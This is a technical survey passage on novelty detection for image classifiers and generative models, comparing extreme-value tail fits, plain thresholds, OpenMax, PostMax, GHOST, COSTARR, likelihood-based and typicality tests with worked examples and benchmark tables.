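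Suppose, for example, that known inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and half of all test inputs are unknown. If the unknown inputs lie between 2 and 3, the best detector accepts everything from 0 to 1 and makes no errors. If they are instead uniform between 0.9 and 1, the best detector rejects everything from 0.9 to 1 and has an error rate of 5%, all from known inputs in that interval.

The training data are the same in both worlds, so an algorithm must treat the interval from 0.9 to 1 the same way in both. Accepting the interval raises its error in the second world from 5% to 50%, while rejecting it raises its error in the first world from zero to 5%. Neither more known data nor a more accurate tail fit can resolve this choice.

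Fang and colleagues also prove that detection can be learnable under stronger conditions, for example when there are finitely many possible inputs, known and unknown inputs never overlap, and the family of detectors is flexible enough. Despite the impossibility result, a detector can be useful without handling every conceivable unknown distribution. Images of digits and garments hardly overlap, but whether their codes overlap depends on the encoder. A latent-space method therefore needs known and unknown inputs to be separate in the data and to remain separate after encoding.

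### Dependence on the representation

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise a different objection: density depends on the coordinates used to describe the data. If an invertible function g turns z into u = g(z), the densities in one dimension are related by

p(u) = p(z) / |g′(z)|

Suppose the codes of known inputs have a standard normal distribution, so the density is about 0.4 at z = 0 and 0.0000015 at z = 5. If we replace each z with its cumulative probability, the codes become uniform between 0 and 1, and both points have a density of one. The new codes contain the same information, but density no longer distinguishes a central input from an extreme one.

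Rescaling the latent space can change which inputs a distance-based detector rejects, even when the model's outputs stay the same. Suppose the codes of known inputs follow a standard normal distribution in two dimensions, and an unknown input has its code at (4, 0). The detector rejects this input because its distance from the mean, 4, exceeds the 95% cut-off of 2.45. If the encoder multiplied the second coordinate by 10, the decoder and classifier could divide it by 10 and produce identical outputs. The cut-off would rise to about 20, however, and the detector would accept the same input, whose distance would still be 4.

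In a variational autoencoder, the penalty discourages this change because it pushes the variance of the codes towards one, but it does not fix the geometry completely. For example, rotating every two-dimensional code around the origin by an angle that depends on its length leaves a standard normal distribution unchanged but alters which codes point in similar directions. The Gaussian form of the encoder's distributions limits such distortions but does not exclude them all.

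The ratio of the known density to the unknown density stays the same under an invertible change of coordinates, because the change divides both densities by the same factor. Thresholding this ratio gives the highest possible detection rate for any false-rejection rate, but computing it requires the unknown distribution. Without that distribution, the choice of representation has to supply an assumption about which differences matter. This can help if the encoder makes relevant differences large. Le Lan and Dinh's argument does not rule that out, because it shows only that the density alone cannot guarantee novelty detection.

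### Do common detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that these detectors are designed to measure the wrong thing. Feature-based detectors measure whether an input's features lie far from those of the training data, and detectors based on class probabilities measure whether the classifier is uncertain about the label. Neither measures whether the input comes from another distribution. An ambiguous image from the training distribution can have an uncertain label, and a dog can have the features of a cat even if the training data contains no dogs.

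Li and colleagues contend that larger models, more training data, Bayesian uncertainty and training on examples of outliers do not remove this mismatch. Their main experiments concern supervised classifiers, but they also argue that generative models have fundamental limitations of their own. OpenVAE's decoder partly addresses one of the causes they identify, the loss of features that do not help classification, but it need not preserve features that are constant in training.

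A stronger reply is that a detector can be useful without answering the exact question. Latent distance works as a proxy wherever the encoder separates known from unknown inputs, and OpenVAE flagged at least 94% of every unknown dataset in the journal article. Li and colleagues accept that feature-based detectors sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks. The dispute is over whether success on one kind of unknown data justifies confidence about another. Li and colleagues found that the most useful features change from one unknown dataset to the next, which is evidence that it does not.

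The impossibility result also applies to any replacement trained only on known data. Such a method cannot determine in general whether an input comes from another distribution without some assumption about unknown inputs. A good tail fit can estimate, without that assumption, what fraction of known inputs lie at least a given distance from their class mean. This estimate may be enough to decide whether a person should look at an input at that distance.

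## Does the tail fit improve on a plain threshold?

A detector can use latent distances without fitting a distribution to them, by rejecting any input whose distance to the nearest class mean exceeds a quantile of the distances for known inputs. A tail fit is worth its extra parameters only if it does something this simpler rule cannot.

### The ranking within one class

For a single class, the outlier probability ω rises with distance, so a rejection threshold Ω gives the same decisions as a distance cut-off of τ + λ[−log(1 − Ω)]^(1/κ). The fit cannot give an unknown input a higher ω than a known one that lies farther from the class mean, so it cannot improve the ranking or the AUROC, apart from the effect of ties.

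Ties arise because ω is zero for every distance below the shift τ. With a 5% tail, 95% of the known inputs in the class score zero. If 10% of the unknown inputs also lie below τ, then 9.5% of all pairs of a known and an unknown input are tied. Each tie counts as half, so these pairs add 0.0475 to the AUROC. The raw distances would order the same pairs and could add anywhere from 0 to 0.095. If unknown inputs tend to lie farther out than known ones below τ too, the fit slightly lowers the AUROC.

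Rounding also causes ties at large distances. In single-precision arithmetic, 1 − e^(−x) rounds to one for every x above about 17. With τ = 0.10, λ = 0.02 and κ = 1, all distances above 0.45 receive the same ω.

### Distances from different classes

With several classes, the fit can change the ranking because each class has its own shift and scale. Suppose a compact class A and a broad class B both have κ = 1 and a 5% tail:

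| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Shift τ | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Scale λ | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Distance of a new code | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Outlier probability ω | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| 99.5% quantile of known distances | 0.146 | 0.530 |

The two new codes belong to different inputs, and each lies far from the other class. At Ω = 0.9, the detector rejects the code near A and accepts the one near B. No single distance cut-off can give both results, because the rejected code is closer to its class mean than the accepted one is to its own.

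A separate cut-off for each class can match the tail fit's decisions. The 99.5% quantiles in the last row reject the code near A, accept the one near B, and agree with Ω = 0.9 for every other code as well. The smallest ω exceeds 0.9 only when a code lies beyond the quantile of every class. A user can read these quantiles off a sorted list of distances without fitting anything.

The example also shows why class-specific cut-offs can matter. If A and B are equally common, a single cut-off with an overall false-rejection rate of 0.5% lies at 0.461. It rejects 1% of the inputs in B and almost none in A. It also accepts unknown codes up to 0.461 from A, more than three times the distance that A's own quantile allows. But the single cut-off rejects an unknown code 0.50 from B, which B's quantile of 0.530 would accept. Which rule detects more unknown inputs therefore depends on where those inputs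 lie.

A quantile read off a sorted list is less precise than one from a curve that fits well, but the difference is small at this false-rejection rate. In a class of 6,000, 30 distances should lie beyond the 99.5% quantile. If the tail is exponential, the large-sample standard error of the quantile is about 0.18λ from the sorted list and 0.15λ from a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) with a free shape. For class B, these are 0.018 and 0.015. A slightly wrong curve could easily add more error than a good fit removes.

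A user can rank inputs over the whole range of distances by dividing each distance by the quantile of its class. The code near A then scores 1.37 and the code near B scores 0.66. This method needs one number per class, whereas the Weibull fit needs three and produces ties below the shift.

### Cut-offs beyond the observed distances

The fit has a clearer advantage when the target false-rejection rate is so low that hardly any measured distances lie beyond the cut-off. Suppose a class of 6,000 has a threshold of u = 0.30, above which 5% of the distances lie, and a GPD scale of σ = 0.03. The user wants to reject only one known input in 10,000. On average, 0.6 of the 6,000 distances would exceed the right cut-off, so a sorted list cannot locate it. The tail quantile formula can, but the answer depends on the shape parameter ξ:

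| Shape ξ | Cut-off for a rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 |

Assuming the wrong shape can set the cut-off too high. If the true shape is zero, a cut-off of 0.41 rejects about 14 known inputs in 10,000, while a cut-off of 0.67 rejects about one in 4.5 million. The higher cut-off leaves a wide region where the detector accepts unknown inputs unnecessarily.

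The tail fit makes it possible to estimate the cut-off, but sampling error keeps the estimate rough even when the family of curves is right. For 300 excesses and a true shape of zero, the large-sample standard error of the cut-off is about 0.025. A 95% interval runs from roughly 0.44 to 0.54. The actual false-rejection rate is about 1 in 2,000 at the lower end and 1 in 50,000 at the upper end.

A plain cut-off can also reach low false-rejection rates, down to a limit that depends on the amount of data. If the cut-off is the largest of n held-out distances, a new known input from the same distribution exceeds it with probability 1/(n + 1) on average, whatever the shape of the tail. For 6,000 distances this is 1 in 6,001. Pooling classes lowers the limit. If a user divides each distance by a quantile of its own class and pools ten classes of 6,000 distances each, about six of the 60,000 values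 lie beyond the 1-in-10,000 point. A cut-off at that point has a false-rejection rate with a standard error of about 40% of the target. It controls only the overall rate, so a class with an unusually long tail could still account for most of the rejections.

Extrapolation is therefore useful for rates below about 1/n, where n is the number of held-out inputs, or for setting separate low rates for small classes. In small classes, though, the tail is fitted to few excesses.

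### What the OpenVAE experiments compare

Mundt and colleagues set the cut-offs for entropy and for the latent fit by the same rule, accepting 95% of the validation data. The comparison shows which score better separates known from unknown inputs at that false-rejection rate. It does not isolate the contribution of the Weibull curve, because entropy measures the classifier's uncertainty while the other score measures distance in the latent space. The results table of the workshop study has no column for the same cosine distance without a fit.

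The fitted Weibull curves make little difference at this operating point. Holding out 5% of the 60,000 clothing images gives 3,000 for validation, of which 150 lie beyond the cut-off. With that many images, a plain quantile of any score gives a false-rejection rate of 5% with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. If validation distances match the training distances, the validation rule sets Ω close to zero, where the scale and shape of the curves hardly matter.

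A direct test would compute three scores from the same latent codes: the smallest distance to a class mean, the smallest distance divided by its class quantile, and the smallest ω. Each score's cut-off would be set to accept 95% of validation inputs. The difference in detection performance between the raw and scaled distances would then measure the value of class-specific scales, and any further gain from ω would come from the fitted curve. The test needs no retraining because the codes already exist.

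### Softmax and logit thresholds

Researchers have run much larger comparisons on ordinary image classifiers, using features from the last layers rather than latent codes from a generative model. These comparisons bear on OpenVAE only indirectly, but they do test OpenMax and the Extreme Value Machine, which both use Weibull fits, against thresholds that involve no fit.

The simplest such threshold applies to the maximum softmax probability, the probability that the classifier assigns to its predicted class. Another applies to the maximum logit, the highest class score before the softmax. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 10, 5 and 5 give the same top probability (98.7%) as scores of 6, 1 and 1. The maximum logits are 10 and 6, so they still reflect the overall strength of the response, which is often weaker for unknown objects.

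In *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) compared these thresholds with OpenMax and the Extreme Value Machine on three tests built from ImageNet. The easiest test uses dog breeds as the known classes and distant categories, such as vehicles and food, as the unknown ones. The intermediate test uses hunting dogs as the known classes and other four-legged animals as the unknown ones. In the hardest test, known and unknown classes come from the same broad categories.

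They trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, for each design and applied every method to the same network. The table gives the AUROC, then the share of known images that the system accepts and classifies correctly when it accepts 10% of unknown images.

| Method | Distant unknowns | Intermediate | Similar unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.881 / 55.0% | 0.773 / 44.0% | 0.801 / 54.0% |
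| Maximum logit | 0.969 / 65.6% | 0.852 / 50.1% | 0.836 / 51.9% |
| OpenMax | 0.920 / 61.6% | 0.759 / 41.6% | 0.810 / 54.6% |
| Extreme Value Machine | 0.916 / 58.9% | 0.820 / 45.2% | 0.815 / 52.4% |

The maximum logit has the highest AUROC in all three designs. OpenMax improves on the maximum softmax for distant unknowns, does worse in the intermediate design and performs about the same for similar unknowns. Bisgin and colleagues conclude that none of the methods offers a reasonable improvement over the softmax threshold when known and unknown classes are alike.

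They also object to judging methods by AUROC, because it averages over cut-offs that nobody would use. With distant unknowns, OpenMax did better than the maximum logit at strict cut-offs. When the system accepted only 1% of unknown images, OpenMax classified 55.4% of known images correctly and the maximum logit 50.3%. At 0.1%, the figures were 27.9% and 14.2%. The lead was larger on another network, which Bisgin and colleagues trained to spread its prediction evenly over the known classes when given an image from none of them. On that network, OpenMax scored 58.6% to the maximum logit's 49.6% at the 1% cut-off, and 36.2% to 21.1% at 0.1%. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the Weibull fit, because OpenMax also uses distances to class means, which the logit threshold ignores.

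For similar unknowns, no cut-off on the maximum softmax or on OpenMax could bring the share of unknown images accepted down to 1%, because too many of them had a top probability that rounded to one. A cut-off on the maximum logit did reach 1%, with 21.1% of known images classified correctly. Converting a score to a probability can therefore lose part of the ranking through rounding, even though the function is strictly increasing.

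### How the large-scale tests tuned OpenMax

OpenMax also benefited from tuning that the plain thresholds did not need. Bisgin and colleagues tried 96 combinations of settings on validation data that included images from outside the known classes. With the ordinary softmax-trained network, the best tail sizes were 1,000, 1,000 and 750 distances per class. ImageNet classes have at most about 1,300 training images, so these "tails" contain most of a class, and the limit theorems for extremes do not justify fitting a curve to them.

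One tuned setting multiplies the training distances by a constant before the fit. The best values were 2.0, 2.3 and 2.3. The constant would cancel out if it also applied to new distances, so it pushes the fitted boundary outwards by that factor. A cut-off of 0.146 would move to between 0.29 and 0.34. Bisgin and colleagues suspect that they needed the constant because features of training images follow a different distribution from those of new images. After this correction, the Weibull curve is an adjustable function fitted to the validation data, and it no longer estimates a false-rejection rate from the training distances.

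Bisgin and colleagues searched tail sizes up to 1,000 and values of the constant up to 2.3. The chosen values often lie at the edge of these ranges, so a wider search might have improved OpenMax somewhat. They found no clear pattern in the best settings across designs and recommend tuning for every new application.

The Extreme Value Machine needed the opposite correction, with constants between 0.3 and 0.5 to shrink the distances between classes. Bisgin and colleagues attribute its weak results to its reliance on other known classes to predict where unknown ones will lie. Vignotto and Engelke had raised a similar objection.

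### PostMax and GHOST

PostMax, which Cruz and colleagues introduced in 2024, still uses extreme value theory. It divides an image's maximum logit by the length of its feature vector, then fits a single GPD to the resulting values for correctly classified training images of all classes. The fitted distribution function converts the value for a new image into a probability that the image is known.

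The ranking argument applies to PostMax because it uses a single GPD. The conversion is an increasing function of one number, so it leaves the AUROC unchanged apart from ties. Any advantage in AUROC over the maximum logit must come from dividing that logit by the length of the feature vector. Suppose one image has a maximum logit of 12 and a feature vector of length 30, and another has 10 and 20. The maximum logit ranks the first image as more familiar, but the divided scores of 0.4 and 0.5 rank the second as more familiar.

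Without a bias term, the logit of a class is the length of the feature vector times the length of the class's weight vector times the cosine of the angle between them. Dividing by the feature length leaves a score that depends only on the feature vector's direction, much like OpenVAE's cosine distance. This helps if unknown images produce longer feature vectors than known ones, as Cruz and colleagues observed, but other studies have found that unknown images produce shorter ones. In that case, the division raises their scores relative to those of known images and makes them harder to detect.

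*GHOST* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) abandoned extreme value theory. Its co-author Terrance Boult helped develop both OpenMax and the Extreme Value Machine. The paper lists three difficulties from practical experience with such methods: outliers and mislabelled images distort fits that rest on a few extreme values, tuning the settings is resource-intensive, and a single distance discards much of the information in the features.

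The first objection depends on the tail size. If a tail has 20 excesses with a mean of 1, and a mislabelled image changes one of them from 1 to 20, the scale of an exponential fit rises by 95%. With 300 excesses, as in a 5% tail from a class of 6,000, it rises by about 6%. The objection therefore applies fully to the 20 distances that OpenMax originally used, but much less to the larger tail.

GHOST computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every feature for each class, using correctly classified training images. For a new image, it takes the predicted class and adds up the standardised deviations over all D features:

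s = Σ |φ_d − μ_d| / σ_d

Here φ_d is the value of feature d. The score is the maximum logit divided by s, and the detector rejects images whose score is too low. If the features of known images are normally distributed, their standardised deviations average about 0.8. For an unknown image whose features are all two standard deviations from the class mean, the average is about 2.0. If both images had the same maximum logit, the unknown image's score would be about 40% of that of a typical known image.

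GHOST's score uses only means and standard deviations and never computes a Gaussian probability, despite the Gaussian hypothesis in its name. The score is a distance in which each feature has its own scale for each class. It requires no tail size, but the cut-off must still be set from data.

### Results from 2026

van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, repeated the three ImageNet tests with newly trained ResNet-50 networks and included PostMax and GHOST. The table uses the same two measures as before, for networks trained only on known classes.

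| Method | Distant unknowns | Intermediate | Similar unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.953 / 71.8% | 0.801 / 50.5% | 0.864 / 64.9% |
| Maximum logit | 0.985 / 76.6% | 0.878 / 58.9% | 0.877 / 62.6% |
| OpenMax | 0.987 / 76.6% | 0.834 / 51.5% | 0.864 / 64.6% |
| PostMax | 0.980 / 75.9% | 0.882 / 59.9% | 0.887 / 66.3% |
| GHOST | 0.991 / 77.0% | 0.889 / 61.3% | 0.886 / 65.9% |

OpenMax performs about as well as the maximum logit on distant unknowns, but its AUROC is 0.044 lower in the intermediate design. On similar unknowns, it again does no better than the maximum softmax. GHOST and PostMax are the two best methods in the harder designs. GHOST has no tail fit, and PostMax's tail fit cannot affect the AUROC. The two methods' results differ only slightly, and each figure comes from a single trained network, so their order is uncertain.

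Which method does best also depends on the scale of the test. On small images from four CIFAR10 classes, with ten CIFAR100 classes as unknowns, the maximum logit had the highest average AUROC over five trials (0.966), ahead of GHOST (0.951) and OpenMax (0.945). At the cut-off that accepts 1% of unknown images, GHOST classified 28.1% of known images correctly, compared with 72.5% for the maximum logit. On distant ImageNet unknowns, GHOST did best at the same 1% acceptance rate, classifying 71.4% of known images correctly. OpenVAE's detection tests all used small images, so even a favourable ablation on them would not show how well the tail fit works at a larger scale.

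### The quality of the classifier

The two studies used the same test designs, so the effects of better training and better scoring can be roughly compared. The classifiers of van den Bergh and colleagues were more accurate on known classes than those in the 2024 study, at 77.4%, 74.0% and 85.7% in the three designs, compared with 67.8%, 68.3% and 77.7%. The AUROC of the plain softmax threshold was also higher, by 0.072, 0.028 and 0.063. Replacing that threshold with OpenMax never raised the AUROC by more than 0.04 in either study. Training differed in several ways between the studies, so the comparison does not show which change helped, but it suggests that the classifier can matter more than the Weibull fit.

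Vaze and colleagues had gone further in 2022, showing that ordinary classifiers scored by maximum logit can match or exceed dedicated open-set methods once researchers optimise the classifiers' accuracy on known classes (recounted in *SmoothOperator*, Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026). Bisgin and colleagues consider this conclusion misleading, because the maximum logit has the best AUROC but does not perform best at every strict cut-off. The OpenMax results on distant unknowns support this criticism.

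Bahavan and colleagues improve the features instead of the score. During training, they soften an image's class label more when the network already separates that class clearly from its closest competitor. This makes the clusters of known classes more compact. On a benchmark whose unknown classes share many visual attributes with the known ones, the method raised AUROC and classification accuracy by up to 4.7%. A tail fit applied after training cannot produce such a change because it does not alter the features.

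Training on real images from outside the known classes had mixed effects. When van den Bergh and colleagues added an extra class for such images, the softmax threshold's AUROC in the intermediate design rose from 0.801 to 0.845, slightly above OpenMax's score without the extra training images. When the unknowns were similar to the known classes, the threshold's AUROC stayed at about 0.865. Another training method shrinks the feature vectors of outside images towards zero. When these images resembled known classes, it also shrank the features of known images, and PostMax's AUROC fell from 0.887 to 0.863.

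### Cosine similarity without a fit

*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest large-scale evidence on an unfitted distance to a class mean. A classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, so a small weight can hide an unusual feature. For example, a feature with a value of 8 and a weight of 0.01 adds only 0.08 to the logit, even if no known image of the class has had such a value. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues therefore propose that a detector should look at features both before and after this weighting, which they call the attenuation hypothesis.

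COSTARR concatenates the feature vector with the weighted feature vector of the predicted class. It measures the cosine similarity between this combined vector and the average such vector for correctly classified training images of that class. It then rescales the similarity and the maximum logit to between 0 and 1 and multiplies them. The method does not fit a distribution or use a separate scale for each class.

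In an ablation, Rabinowitz and colleagues removed the weighted features and the logit, leaving the cosine similarity between the plain feature vector and the nearest class mean, with one cut-off for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. OpenVAE uses the same quantity before its Weibull fit, but on latent codes. The table shows the area under the curve of the share of known images classified correctly against the share of unknown images accepted. The area can be at most the classifier's ordinary accuracy. The unknown images are iNaturalist plant photographs or images from NINCO, a dataset designed to avoid overlap with ImageNet.

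| Network and unknown images | Maximum softmax | Maximum logit | PostMax | Cosine only | COSTARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, iNaturalist | 0.720 | 0.682 | 0.743 | 0.746 | 0.773 |
| ResNet-50, NINCO | 0.664 | 0.625 | 0.624 | 0.681 | 0.699 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H, iNaturalist | 0.810 | 0.794 | 0.834 | 0.835 | 0.838 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H, NINCO | 0.754 | 0.735 | 0.773 | 0.773 | 0.782 |
| Hiera-H, iNaturalist | 0.822 | 0.783 | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.856 |
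| Hiera-H, NINCO | 0.760 | 0.706 | 0.784 | 0.809 | 0.812 |

The plain cosine score beat PostMax in eleven of twelve comparisons, across three networks and four sets of unknown images, and tied in the other. A distance to a class mean can therefore work well at large scale without a fitted tail. Rabinowitz and colleagues did not test whether a Weibull fit for each class would improve the cosine score further. The maximum logit, which ranked first in the 2024 AUROC comparison, did worse than the maximum softmax in every row, so the better of these two plain thresholds also varies with the network and the unknown data.

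Rabinowitz and colleagues warn that some popular sets of unknown images contain many objects from known classes. They cite an estimate of 59.5% for Places, a collection of scene photographs. They inspected the Places images that PostMax rejected and COSTARR accepted, and found that all of them closely resembled ImageNet training images. This supports their view that these were not real mistakes by COSTARR, but the check is one-sided because they did not describe a similar inspection of the images on which COSTARR had the advantage.

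### Thresholds chosen with substitute unknowns

COSTARR's main experiment measures the share of all test images that a system handles correctly at a fixed cut-off. Rabinowitz and colleagues chose each cut-off to maximise this share on validation data, using OpenImage-O images as the unknowns. They then repeated the experiment with validation unknowns from 21K-P Hard, which comes from a collection that overlaps heavily with the known ImageNet classes.

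The change affected PostMax most. With ResNet-50 and iNaturalist as the unknown data, its share of correctly handled images fell from 76.2% to 57.1%. The maximum softmax fell from 74.5% to 70.2%, and COSTARR from 80.4% to 71.8%. The loss was smaller with the stronger Hiera-H network, where PostMax fell from 87.0% to 82.5%.

PostMax's ranking of the test images was the same in both experiments, so the loss came entirely from a badly placed cut-off. Its GPD did not prevent this because the procedure used the stand-in unknowns to choose the cut-off. The choice of stand-in would not have affected a user who set a target false-rejection rate and computed the cut-off from known data.

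The comparisons by Bisgin, van den Bergh, Rabinowitz and their colleagues all evaluate a range of cut-offs or choose one on validation data. None tests a cut-off extrapolated from a fitted tail to a very low false-rejection rate, where the fit could improve on a plain quantile. Such a test needs far more held-out known inputs than the fit does. At a target rate of 1 in 10,000, even 100,000 inputs would produce only about ten false rejections.

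## How does it compare with likelihood and goodness-of-fit tests?

A generative model's likelihood can also serve as a novelty score, with low likelihood suggesting that an input is novel, but models often give unknown inputs a higher likelihood than known ones. Newer methods therefore estimate the density of an encoder's features rather than of pixels, or test whether an input's code looks like a typical draw from the prior.

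### Higher likelihood for unknown data

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, demonstrated the failure with Glow, a normalising flow. A normalising flow is an invertible network f that maps an image x to a latent vector z with as many coordinates as the image. If z has a standard normal prior, the exact log-likelihood is

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂f/∂x|, with z = f(x)

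The determinant measures how much the network stretches the space around x. The results below are in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood.

| Training data | Held-out known images | Unknown images |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |
| CIFAR10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |

A CIFAR10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a difference of 1.075 bits per dimension corresponds to a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times higher for the unknown house numbers. Variational autoencoders and a model that generates images pixel by pixel failed on the same two pairs. OpenVAE's reconstruction criterion also failed on the first pair, missing nearly all the digits after training on clothing. The failure depends on which dataset is used for training, since a Glow model trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR10 the higher likelihood.

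In the CIFAR10 model, log p(z) was slightly lower for house numbers than for known images, as it should be, but the volume term reversed the order. To remove that term's influence, Nalisnick and colleagues trained a version of Glow that stretches space equally for every image, but house numbers still received the higher likelihood.

### Explanations for the failure

One explanation is that the unknown data vary less than the known data. If both have the same mean, the average log-likelihood of the unknown data exceeds that of the known data by approximately

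½ Tr[H(Σ_unknown − Σ_known)]

where Σ is a covariance matrix and H contains the second derivatives of log p at the mean. Near a peak of the density, H is negative, so less variable data receive a higher likelihood. CIFAR10 and SVHN have similar pixel means, but SVHN has less variance in all three colour channels. For a standard normal distribution in 60 dimensions, points with the same centre and half the spread have a log-density that is 22.5 higher on average. A one-sided latent distance accepts such points too.

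Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, attribute the failure to image complexity. They averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks of pixels, and the likelihood rose as the images became simpler. For models trained on CIFAR10, the correlation between log-likelihood and compressed file size was below −0.9. They therefore proposed the score

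S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

where L(x) is the compressed size and both terms are in bits per dimension. This compares the model with a general-purpose compressor. With Glow trained on CIFAR10, the correction raised the AUROC from 0.083 to 0.950 on SVHN and from 0.582 to 0.736 on CIFAR100. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that complexity strongly affects the likelihoods of diffusion models too.

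The correction does not always help. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, tried it on a model trained on CelebA face photographs. The AUROC fell from 0.728 to 0.224 on CIFAR10 and from 0.179 to 0.077 on SVHN.

A third explanation is that, in high dimensions, the points of highest density can lie outside the typical set, the region that contains nearly all the probability. In a high-dimensional normal distribution, for example, density is highest at the centre, but almost no samples fall near it. A model can therefore assign high density to images of house numbers and still almost never generate one.

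Other researchers, including Zhang and colleagues (as recounted by Bomatter and colleagues), blame errors in the fitted model. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) points to using a single set of parameters when many others would also explain the training data. But averaging five Glow models left the result almost unchanged. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020), Wang, Dai and colleagues also reproduced the failure with a single multivariate normal distribution fitted to pixels, whose likelihood had an AUROC of 0.02 for CIFAR10 against SVHN. The failure therefore does not require a deep network, although estimation errors may make it worse.

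### The typicality test

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed rejecting likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low. For a batch of M inputs, they compute

ε = |(1/M) Σ −log p(xₘ) − Ĥ|

where Ĥ is the average negative log-likelihood of the training data. To set the cut-off, they repeatedly draw M validation inputs with replacement, compute ε each time and take the 99% quantile.

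Larger batches make the test more powerful if all the inputs in a batch come from the same source. The standard deviation of the average falls as 1/√M for a batch of M inputs, so a shift of one standard deviation for single inputs becomes five standard deviations for a batch of 25. With Glow trained on CIFAR10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of SVHN images and every batch of ten, while rejecting about 1% of known batches. It flagged only about 20% of CIFAR100 batches, even with 150 images in each. For Glow trained on CelebA, the average likelihood of CIFAR images was closer to Ĥ than the average for held-out faces was, so no cut-off could reliably separate them.

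One baseline, a two-sided latent distance, measured how far a flow's latent vector lay from the sphere of radius √d, where d is the number of dimensions. With a flow trained on images of clothing, it flagged 96% of pairs from NotMNIST, a set of printed letters, but no MNIST batches of any size tested. A test can therefore miss novel data even if it rejects unusually small distances as well as large ones.

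Nalisnick and colleagues also point out that an earlier extreme value method by Clifton and colleagues does not flag unusually high densities. A test that fits a tail only to low likelihoods would accept the house-number images, however good the fit, because their likelihoods are high.

### Density of an encoder's features

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, moved density estimation from pixels to the features of a classifier:

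1. Pass the training images through a ResNet-18 classifier that has already learned the known classes. Keep the 512 features before its final layer and standardise them.
2. Add random noise to these feature vectors and train a diffusion model to predict the noise. The noisy vector is z_t = α_t z + σ_t ε, where ε is standard normal and σ_t grows with the time t.
3. For a new input, use the noise predictions in a differential equation, dz/dt = f(z, t), that carries the feature vector to a point z(T) in a normal prior without adding randomness.
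4. Compute the log-density from the prior density at that point and the accumulated change in volume:

log p₀(z) = log p_T(z(T)) + ∫₀ᵀ ∇·f(z(t), t) dt

They tested this exact density, the prior term log p_T alone and a third score called Top-K Diffusion Loss. For each of the classifier's five most probable classes, the third score measures the diffusion model's error in predicting the noise when conditioned on that class. It then applies a softmax to the negated errors and takes the largest value. The score ranges from 0.2, when all five classes fit equally well, to nearly 1, when one fits much better than the rest.

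Järve and colleagues prove that thresholding the density of known inputs gives the best possible AUROC if unknown inputs are uniformly distributed over the space. The likelihood ratio is then a constant divided by that density, so the density and the ratio give the same novelty ranking. But the features of unknown inputs may not be uniformly distributed, and no density estimate can correct feature collapse.

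The tests used OpenOOD, a standard collection of benchmarks. Each cell gives the AUROC on unknown images that resemble the known ones, followed by the AUROC on unknown images that differ more from them.

| Score | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact density | 0.873 / 0.917 | 0.762 / 0.794 | 0.522 / 0.638 |
| Prior density | 0.894 / 0.925 | 0.759 / 0.781 | 0.591 / 0.711 |
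| Top-K Diffusion Loss | 0.877 / 0.904 | 0.795 / 0.768 | 0.809 / 0.857 |
| Normal distribution, uncorrelated features | 0.692 / 0.754 | 0.705 / 0.672 | 0.709 / 0.772 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.906 / 0.930 | 0.802 / 0.824 | 0.816 / 0.932 |

Järve and colleagues report that their densities perform comparably to leading detectors. This roughly holds for CIFAR10, but on ImageNet-200 both densities do worse than a simple normal distribution. The researchers suspect that the diffusion model was too small for 200 classes. Top-K Diffusion Loss was more stable but trailed the nearest-neighbour distance in all six comparisons.

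### Signal in the Noise

Signal in the Noise (SITN) tests whether an input's latent vector looks like random noise. In an earlier, related test from 2020, Wang and colleagues predicted each pixel from earlier ones and checked whether the prediction errors were correlated, which would indicate structure the model had not learned from known images.

Bomatter and colleagues use a continuous normalising flow, which moves points from noise to images by following a learned velocity. They train it on mixtures (1 − t)z + tx of a noise vector z and an image x, where the target velocity is x − z. Running the flow backwards turns a new image into a noise vector, whose values (3,072 for a 32 by 32 colour image) should resemble independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

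SITN computes two statistics from this single vector. The Anderson–Darling statistic compares the sorted values with the standard normal distribution function Φ:

A = −D − Σᵢ [(2i − 1)/D] [log Φ(z₍ᵢ₎) + log(1 − Φ(z₍D+1−i₎))]

Here D is the number of values. A large A indicates the wrong mean, spread or shape. The other statistic is the standard deviation of the vector's power spectrum divided by the mean of that spectrum, which measures how much strength varies across frequencies. It should be close to one for independent noise and higher if a repeating pattern remains.

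The method then replaces each statistic with its quantile among held-out known images and uses the larger quantile as the score. A cut-off of 0.95 on this score would reject too many known images, 9.75% of them if the two statistics were independent. The final calibration therefore uses a separate half of the held-out data to find the cut-off.

Bomatter and colleagues compared SITN with several scores from the same flow, including Density of States Estimation (DoSE), which checks whether the likelihood and its two components have unusual values. The table shows the AUROC for single images.

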